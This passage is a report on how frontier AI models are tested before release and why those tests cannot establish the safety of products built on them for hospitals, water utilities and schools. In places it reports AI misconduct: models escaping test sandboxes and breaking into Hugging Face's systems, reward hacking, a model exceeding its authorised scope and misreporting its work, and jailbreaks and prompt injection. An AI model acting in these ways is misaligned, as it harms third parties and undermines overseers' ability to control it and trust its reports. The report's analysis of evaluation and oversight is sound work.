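# Checking AI from frontier model release to use in hospitals, water systems and schools

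## Who builds, adapts and runs AI in public services, and what is checked at release

Some hospitals, water utilities and schools now use software built on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Few of these organizations train their own models. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model, another company often builds a product from it, and the hospital, utility or school uses the product. Before the model is released, the company that trained it runs release evaluations, which test the model's capabilities and the safeguards around it. Outside firms and government institutes sometimes run their own tests.

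Release evaluations provide one part of what engineers call assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both the evaluations and the US government's arrangements for examining the strongest models changed considerably during 2026. Several models also broke out of their developers' test environments that year.

### One model, three roles

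The developer is the company that trains the model, first on a very large body of text and other data, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. This later stage partly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Most developers sell access to the finished model over the internet. Some publish its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the "open-weight" model on their own machines. Either way, the model comes without a particular hospital's current drug guidelines or the live readings from a town's waterworks.

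The integrator is the company that builds the model into a product. It writes instructions that describe the model's job, which the model receives before every conversation. It sets up document retrieval, so that when a user asks a question, the product searches a store of files and passes the relevant extracts to the model with the question. It connects tools that let the model look up a record, do a calculation, send a message or change a setting. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. The integrator also sets limits, such as read-only access to a database or a rule that a person must approve each action.

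The deployer is the hospital, utility, school or other body that uses the product in its own work. It decides who gets the product, what they may use it for and how closely people check its output. One organisation can hold two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and integrator of ChatGPT, and a large hospital with its own programmers can be both integrator and deployer if it builds a product on a rented model. Each role carries different legal duties.

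Suppose a software firm sells hospitals an assistant for ward staff. It searches the hospital's prescribing guidelines and reads the patient's record through a tool. A junior doctor asks it for a dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, for an 82-year-old woman with failing kidneys. Whether the answer is right depends on the model, which guideline the search found, and whether the latest blood result had reached the record. A wrong dose is a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm.

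In a water utility's control room, the same model might read sensor data from the treatment works and recommend a chlorine dose, which an operator then enters by hand. The pumps and valves run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that drive physical equipment. If the integrator gives the model a tool that writes directly to those controllers, a wrong dose could reach the water supply without an operator checking it first.

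A school might buy a homework tutor that is instructed to give hints rather than answers and that draws on the school's own maths course. The hazards are less physical. A pupil may persuade the tutor to do the homework, or may write to it late in the evening about trouble at home, when no teacher is there to read the message.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts it into sixteen sectors, including health care, water and energy. Hospitals and utilities almost everywhere therefore qualify, including small ones. The Rural Health Information Hub's *EOP* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 executive order on AI, says the government wants to give operators such as rural hospitals and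 local utilities easier access to AI-enabled cybersecurity tools.

Countries differ on whether schools count as critical infrastructure. The United States counts education facilities as a subsector of its government facilities sector. The United Kingdom's list of national infrastructure sectors includes health, water and energy but not education, and the eleven sectors in the European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities also exclude it. Australia's law covers higher education and research but not schools. The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI in education as high-risk, but under a separate heading from critical infrastructure. A rule or subsidy written for "critical infrastructure" may therefore cover a town's hospital and waterworks but not its secondary school.

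### What release evaluations test

Developers check most closely for capabilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's main procedure for this, which tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (it did not exist before the model) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

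The framework is changing. In May, OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In it, OpenAI notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

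A second group of tests, for misuse, checks whether users can get at harmful abilities that the developer has tried to block. Testers send the model forbidden requests and count the refusals. In red-teaming, specialists try to get past the safeguards with role-play, false claims of authority or persistence. A method that works is called a jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

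Refusal counts are a crude measure, as Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that Business Standard summarised. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well, although a person in distress may need a kind reply and directions to human help. Tests that use single questions also miss slow manipulation. In Anthropic's example, a user pretends to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and only the whole conversation reveals the romance scam. Anthropic's remedy is to have one AI model play the user over many turns and to fail the tested model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. The company also warned that a model may recognise test questions from its training data and pass for that reason alone.

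Tests of how a model behaves as an agent have grown fastest in importance, because an agent can do damage without being asked to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests. Its October update has entries for obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and being honest with users, and a separate test for a broken search tool. Another entry covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The same card has tests closer to the daily work of public services: two health benchmarks (HealthBench and MentalHealthBench), a check on hallucinations (confident false statements) and a check on replies to users under 18.

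Methods for testing AI agents are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the end result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake made along the way. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), found no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

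Results also vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of independent tests in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of its figures. Within fifteen attempts at prompt injection, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. The rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, though it developed another set of benchmarks with Nvidia. These figures can help an integrator choose between models if it considers which risks its own product faces. For example, a tutor that reads only the school's files is much less exposed to prompt injection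 than an assistant that reads incoming email.

### Who runs the tests, and what they decide

Developers do most of the testing themselves. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. An internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may take part.

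OpenAI's protections change as a model moves from training to use. During training, OpenAI trusts the model least and relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments with no live internet connection. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of these sandboxes. Later, when the model has to reach real systems to be useful, OpenAI relies more on controls in the surrounding software and on alignment, the degree to which the model behaves as its makers intend. The internal stage already resembles ordinary office use. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack and code repositories.

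OpenAI tightened these rules after models under test escaped their sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has also begun work on safety cases for training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading developers, have recently given outside evaluators more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will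 analyse models while they train. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The Associated Press pointed out that the developers can still limit the evaluators' access and disregard their findings.

These tests help developers decide whether to release a model, hold it back, restrict who gets it, or add safeguards first. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to the user. On 30 November Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks because, Johnson reported, the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for that model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5,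 saying it had fixed the jailbreak, but AISI had no chance to verify the final configuration. Transformer cited this in arguing that developers should not have the final say.

### How the US government assesses the strongest models

US government testing is voluntary and has two tracks. A small centre in the Commerce Department runs the older one. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* explains that developers also hand over versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The centre concentrates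 on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

President Trump created the newer track, which deals with hacking ability, on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses its threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". Infosecurity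 Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that a separate clause excludes any mandatory licence or preclearance.

The White House completed the detailed framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor relayed a report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, an AI tutor built on a low-cost model for schools could go unvetted under the framework.

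Under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. The main published criticism, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that no outsider can catch errors. The federation proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Trusted partner status gives operators of critical infrastructure early access to the strongest models, but no criteria for it exist, and the federation wants public ones.

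"Voluntary" has meant different things in practice. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* carried a report that the White House asked both companies in September to keep new models from the British AISI until US authorities had tested them, but neither company had confirmed it.

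CAISI is poorly equipped for this work. The Associated Press found in November that it had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a news report that three of CAISI's senior staff would move there.

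Most recently, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House in September. On 3 December the two sides set deadlines for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety are due by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those controls are meant to keep models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways.

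### What the tests leave out

Release evaluations test a model and its general safeguards. The ward assistant, the chlorine adviser and the homework tutor may not exist yet when the developer runs these evaluations. OpenAI's criteria for severe risk would also exclude most of what could go wrong with such products. For example, a gentamicin overdose can kill a patient, but hospitals had dosing errors long before they had AI, so the risk probably doesn't meet the criterion of being "net new".

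No release test establishes whether the product gives the right dose on a particular hospital ward, with that hospital's guidelines and that ward's patients. HealthBench scores a model's answers in health conversations generally. It does not cover cases where a search retrieves an outdated guideline or a tired doctor accepts a wrong figure.

A utility would want to know what the product recommends when a chlorine sensor sticks at its last reading, and whether operators can still run the works by hand after a year of following its recommendations. The US cybersecurity assessment measures how well a model can attack computer systems. This helps the utility understand the attacks it may face, but the assessment doesn't test how the product handles a faulty chlorine sensor.

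For the school, the tests on users under 18 check whether replies are suitable for a young person. They do not cover whether pupils learn more maths with the tutor than without it, or whether any adult finds out when a child confides in it.

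## Why a model's test results cannot settle the safety of a system built on it

Safety engineers normally assess a machine where people will use it. They list the hazards there, work out which faults could cause each one, and add controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers of frontier models mostly start instead from what the model can do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developers' approach "upstream" safety and the engineers' approach "downstream" safety.

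### The same machine in two settings

Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and take great care over its control software. In a factory the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, so the main safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone works on it and switch it back on from a safe distance. Engineers at both sites would want to know how strong the robot's grip is, but they could not work out from a grip test which safeguards to install.

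The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse a component separately, before knowing how it will be used, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues consider this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. The supplier has to analyse every layout, which is harder than analysing the one a car maker has chosen. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, and its developer would have to think through the ward assistant, the chlorine adviser, the homework tutor and everything else that customers might build.

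In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless unless a context is specified. For example, a phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

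That essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument was weaker for accidents, which are a large part of the worry in hospitals and water systems. They also made an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. For hospitals and utilities, the robot example supports the claim better than the phishing email.

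One medical experiment suggests how much the setting matters. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The models received either the question alone or the question with one of five additions: a clinician's short explanation, the same explanation with a distracting sentence added, or text from one of three retrieval set-ups. A radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to serious harm. The models chose one of these 12.0% of the time with the question alone and 2.6% of the time with the clinician's explanation. The condition accounted for 45% of the variation in these errors, and the model's family (Llama or Qwen, for example) accounted for 8%.

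Those two percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because the clinicians who wrote the explanations already knew the right answers, which no hospital could know for a real patient. In the four conditions without an explanation, the error rate ranged only from 9.6% to 12.0%. Models in the same family also differ in ways such as size, and the 8% does not include those differences.

Average accuracy was higher when the product used a multi-step search than when it used a simple one, at 78.1% against 76.0%. But dangerous errors that a model repeated consistently when asked again were also more common, at 8.0% against 5.7%. An integrator who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the riskier design. The test was text-only and used models that can run locally, so it left out the leading commercial models.

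### What a run without failures can establish

Suppose an integrator tests its ward assistant on 1,000 questions and finds no dangerous mistakes. If each answer independently has a probability p of containing a dangerous mistake, the chance of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. If p were any higher, the integrator would have found at least one mistake more than 95% of the time.

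Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. Drug-safety staff use it for side effects that nobody suffered during a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

For 1,000 trials the bound is 0.3%. If a group of hospitals uses the assistant 2,000 times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 6 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but the test cannot tell zero from six. More trials help, though slowly:

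| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 2,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 4 a week |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | about 22 a year |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | fewer than 1 a year |

The last row matters because safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, according to McDermid and colleagues. At 2,000 uses a day, the 3 million trials needed would take just over four years, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. McDermid and colleagues point to tests in which jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time, though they add that whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use.

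No one will run 3 million supervised trials of a ward assistant, but engineers can tolerate more errors from a model if something else limits the harm. For example, if a pump controller physically cannot deliver more than a safe amount of chlorine, it matters much less how often the model recommends an absurdly high dose.

The bound is also much weaker for any one kind of case. Suppose 1 question in 100 concerns a drug dose for a patient with failing kidneys, like the gentamicin question. The 1,000 trials then include about 10 of these. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that the rule of three works only for samples of more than about 30, so the bound here comes from the exact formula, which gives 26%. The hospitals would ask about 20 such questions a day, and the test could not rule out five wrong answers a day.

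### When tests do not resemble use

All of this assumes the test cases are a random sample of real use, which they seldom are. People usually write or select test questions, and they tend to make them clear and complete. A benchmark older than the ward's product cannot be a random sample of the questions ward staff will ask.

Small differences in wording can change a model's answer. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a test of 1,664 questions about health records, each asked in two wordings with the same meaning. After an expert had checked the answers, there were 35 cases in which one wording had produced a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Sixteen of those errors, or about 1% of the questions, were clinically significant. That is about three times the upper bound on the failure rate from 1,000 failure-free trials.

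Failures also cluster on particular questions. On the 15 worst questions in the radiology experiment, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer when given only the question. A test that left out questions like these would make the models look far safer. Testing a model on 1,000 rewordings of one easy question provides little more evidence than asking it once.

The system may also change after the test. If the developer updates the model or the hospital replaces its prescribing guideline, the earlier results apply to a system no longer in use. Red-teamers' success rates, on the other hand, can overstate the risk in ordinary use, because red-teamers work much harder to make a model fail than most nurses or pupils would.

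The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the upper bound for 1,000 trials with no recorded failures doubles to 0.6%, or 12 failures a day. Missed failures are a particular concern when another language model marks the answers.

### One model behind many products and checks

Engineers often protect against a fault by adding a second safeguard. They then look for common-cause failures, in which several protections fail at once for the same reason. A flood that stops both the main pump and its backup is an example.

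Suppose the ward assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100 uses, and an automatic checker misses 1 dangerous answer in 100. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, a dangerous answer gets past the checker in 1 use in 10,000. Now suppose both run on the same model, and half of the assistant's dangerous answers come from an error in that model that also makes the checker miss them. A dangerous answer then gets past the checker in about 1 use in 200.

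A shared model can also link organisations that have no other connection. If 300 hospitals buy products from a dozen integrators and every product runs on the same model, a faulty update could affect all 300 at once. There might be no more errors over a year than if each hospital had its own model, but they would happen at the same time, and a doctor seeking a second opinion might get the same wrong answer from another hospital's product.

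McDermid and colleagues expect two models with the same training data to have similar limitations. They also warn that an integrator may adapt one underlying model in two ways and carry the same weakness into both. They therefore doubt proposals to use one AI system to check another, unless the two use different models trained on different data.

Human checkers may not be fully independent either. Language models learn largely from human-written text, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that they may absorb habits of thought that mislead clinicians, such as fixating on a first impression. Clinicians and a model may still make these mistakes on different patients, so the paper advises each site to measure the overlap by giving both the same cases.

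### How often models make the same mistakes

Long before language models, a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson found that programs people had written independently often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Taking a vote among five of the resulting programs on each output raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

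Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve.

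Those studies used models that are now old, but newer studies have similar findings. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

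Figures for pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together, and a group of checks is useless on any case where all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the maths problems, about two and a half times the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. That figure rests on only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

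When three models in the radiology experiment voted with only the question to go on, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. A hospital that treated unanimous agreement as a sign of safety would have accepted all of those answers.

Shared mistakes also distort tests that use a language model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

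A checker can also look competent because it flags nearly everything. Such a checker will catch most errors, but ward staff will soon learn to ignore it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a test in which 15 models read pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Models often gave the same verdict on both notes, even when they had located the relevant passage.

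Multiple-choice tests may inflate the agreement between models, because models can all pick the same tempting wrong option. But models also failed together more often than chance would predict on the programming and maths tests, which had no options. Mixing models helps somewhat. Chen found that a diverse group of models did better than repeated answers from a single model of equal quality. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different brand names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, adapt some of the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. An integrator that wants a second model as a checker therefore needs to measure how often the two fail together on its own task. For a drug dose, a conventional program that applies the hospital's dosing limits is probably a better second check, because it does not share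 the model's training.

### The case for checking at the developer

Hospitals, utilities and schools cannot detect or prevent some risks themselves. The developer has the training data, the unfinished versions of the model and a view of its internal workings. If it hosts the model, it can also spot patterns of attack across many customers. A school with only a chat window cannot realistically find out whether a model is hiding an ability or would work against its developer. Harm can also happen before any organisation deploys a model, as it did in July when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards around it. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed rules fail to address the realities of creating powerful AI safely.

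This is a convincing argument that developers must run their own checks, but those checks are not enough. A model with no hidden aims and well-guarded weights can still recommend the wrong dose if the product gives it an outdated guideline.

A fix by the developer can also reach every user at once. If a model confuses milligrams with micrograms, retraining it could protect thousands of hospitals, including those that never noticed the error, and spare the others from each having to devise a workaround. This advantage is largest for models the developer hosts, because people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep the old version until they replace it.

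Faulty updates spread just as quickly, however, and a change that helps most users can harm some. In the radiology experiment, adding the multi-step search made consistent, dangerous errors less common in 14 models and more common in 18. Updates to a model could have similarly mixed effects on the products built on it, so even though the developer can send a fix to everyone, someone still has to check how it affects the ward assistant.

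Few small hospitals or water utilities could hire people who know how to red-team a language model. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) contrasts a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment firm that uses an off-the-shelf AI tool. McDermid and colleagues say that the regulators of individual industries have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to consider risks outside their fields. It makes sense for a few well-equipped teams to do the difficult general tests once, so that thousands of deployers do not each attempt them badly.

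But besides red-teaming skill, a deployer needs someone who knows how the chlorine sensors fail or which guideline the ward follows, and the developer's staff will rarely know either. As in the electric motor example, covering every possible use in advance takes more work than analysing one actual design. The shortage of red-teaming skill is therefore a good reason to centralise the tests that all uses share, but not to skip the local ones.

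Developers' tests could make the local work easier. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the tests could supply a list of the general ways a model departs from what its makers intend. An engineer would go through the list for one system, using the guide words that chemical plants already use to find hazards, such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". Suppose the developer reports that its model sometimes invents facts. The engineer at the waterworks would ask what happens if the adviser invents a sensor reading, and whether the operator would see the real one before changing the dose. The method is still a research idea, and McDermid and colleagues say it would need software support because people could not do the analysis by hand at the scale and speed of AI deployment.

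## Controlled trials with patients, clinicians and pupils

In most of the tests described so far, a model answered questions and someone marked the answers, with no users involved. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to use an AI product or go without it, so that the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare the results. Trials are slower than benchmarks and cost more, but they can test whether people do better with the product than without it, which is what a hospital or school wants to know. In medicine, several trials have found that people using a model do much worse than the model does alone.

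### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the list of relevant conditions. The trial randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

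When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. Participants without a model chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

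On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations. So the share of right answers fell by roughly 26 percentage points before the model made its suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the participant's final answer.

Part of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and users added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. As for the second loss, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 39% were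 correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Doctors prevent much of the first loss by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's account and a benchmark case, where someone has already selected the relevant facts. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one they finally accepted for 66 patients.

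Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted the poor results. First, they gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Second, they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results did not show which scenarios real people found hard. Developers such as Anthropic, which wants one AI model to play the user in safety tests, therefore need to compare their simulated users with real ones, although newer models may imitate patients better.

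The participants were not ill, and earned £2.25 each for reading about someone else's symptoms. A person in pain might describe their own symptoms better, or might panic and do worse. Low effort can't easily explain the result of the comparison with the control group, though, because that group had the same reasons to hurry.

### Clinicians in Kenya

Medical training does not ensure that people benefit from an AI system's help. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians reasoned no better about diagnoses with a language model than with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. Bean and colleagues cite a similar finding for radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system.

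Two larger studies took place in working clinics. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. Penda gave the model written instructions containing Penda's own protocols and a summary of the relevant guidelines, but did not retrain it. Clinicians had to press a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

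*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Half of the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, got a tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors then reviewed notes from a sample of visits without knowing which group the notes came from. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

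Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly feel better than other patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% said they had not improved, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients have no recorded answer. The reviewers judged only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. When two reviewers read the same notes, they agreed only modestly on whether there had been an error. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

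### How the roll-out changed the result

In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to make sure they acted on it. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The figure was about the same for clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software logged but did not display. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their own rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Most of the error reductions grew as well:

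| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after the active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations (such as lab tests) | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active roll-out. Active roll-out probably did help, but nobody randomised it. During the first month, Penda also rewrote some of the model's instructions and fixed a fault that had delayed the alerts. The table cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of these changes, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

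One death shows how much can depend on the software around the model. Early in the first month, a clinician in the AI group saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. A test of GPT-4o on the same notes would have counted its answer as a success. The infant died, and it is unclear whether the clinician ever saw the alerts, because red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen at that time.

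### The second Kenyan trial

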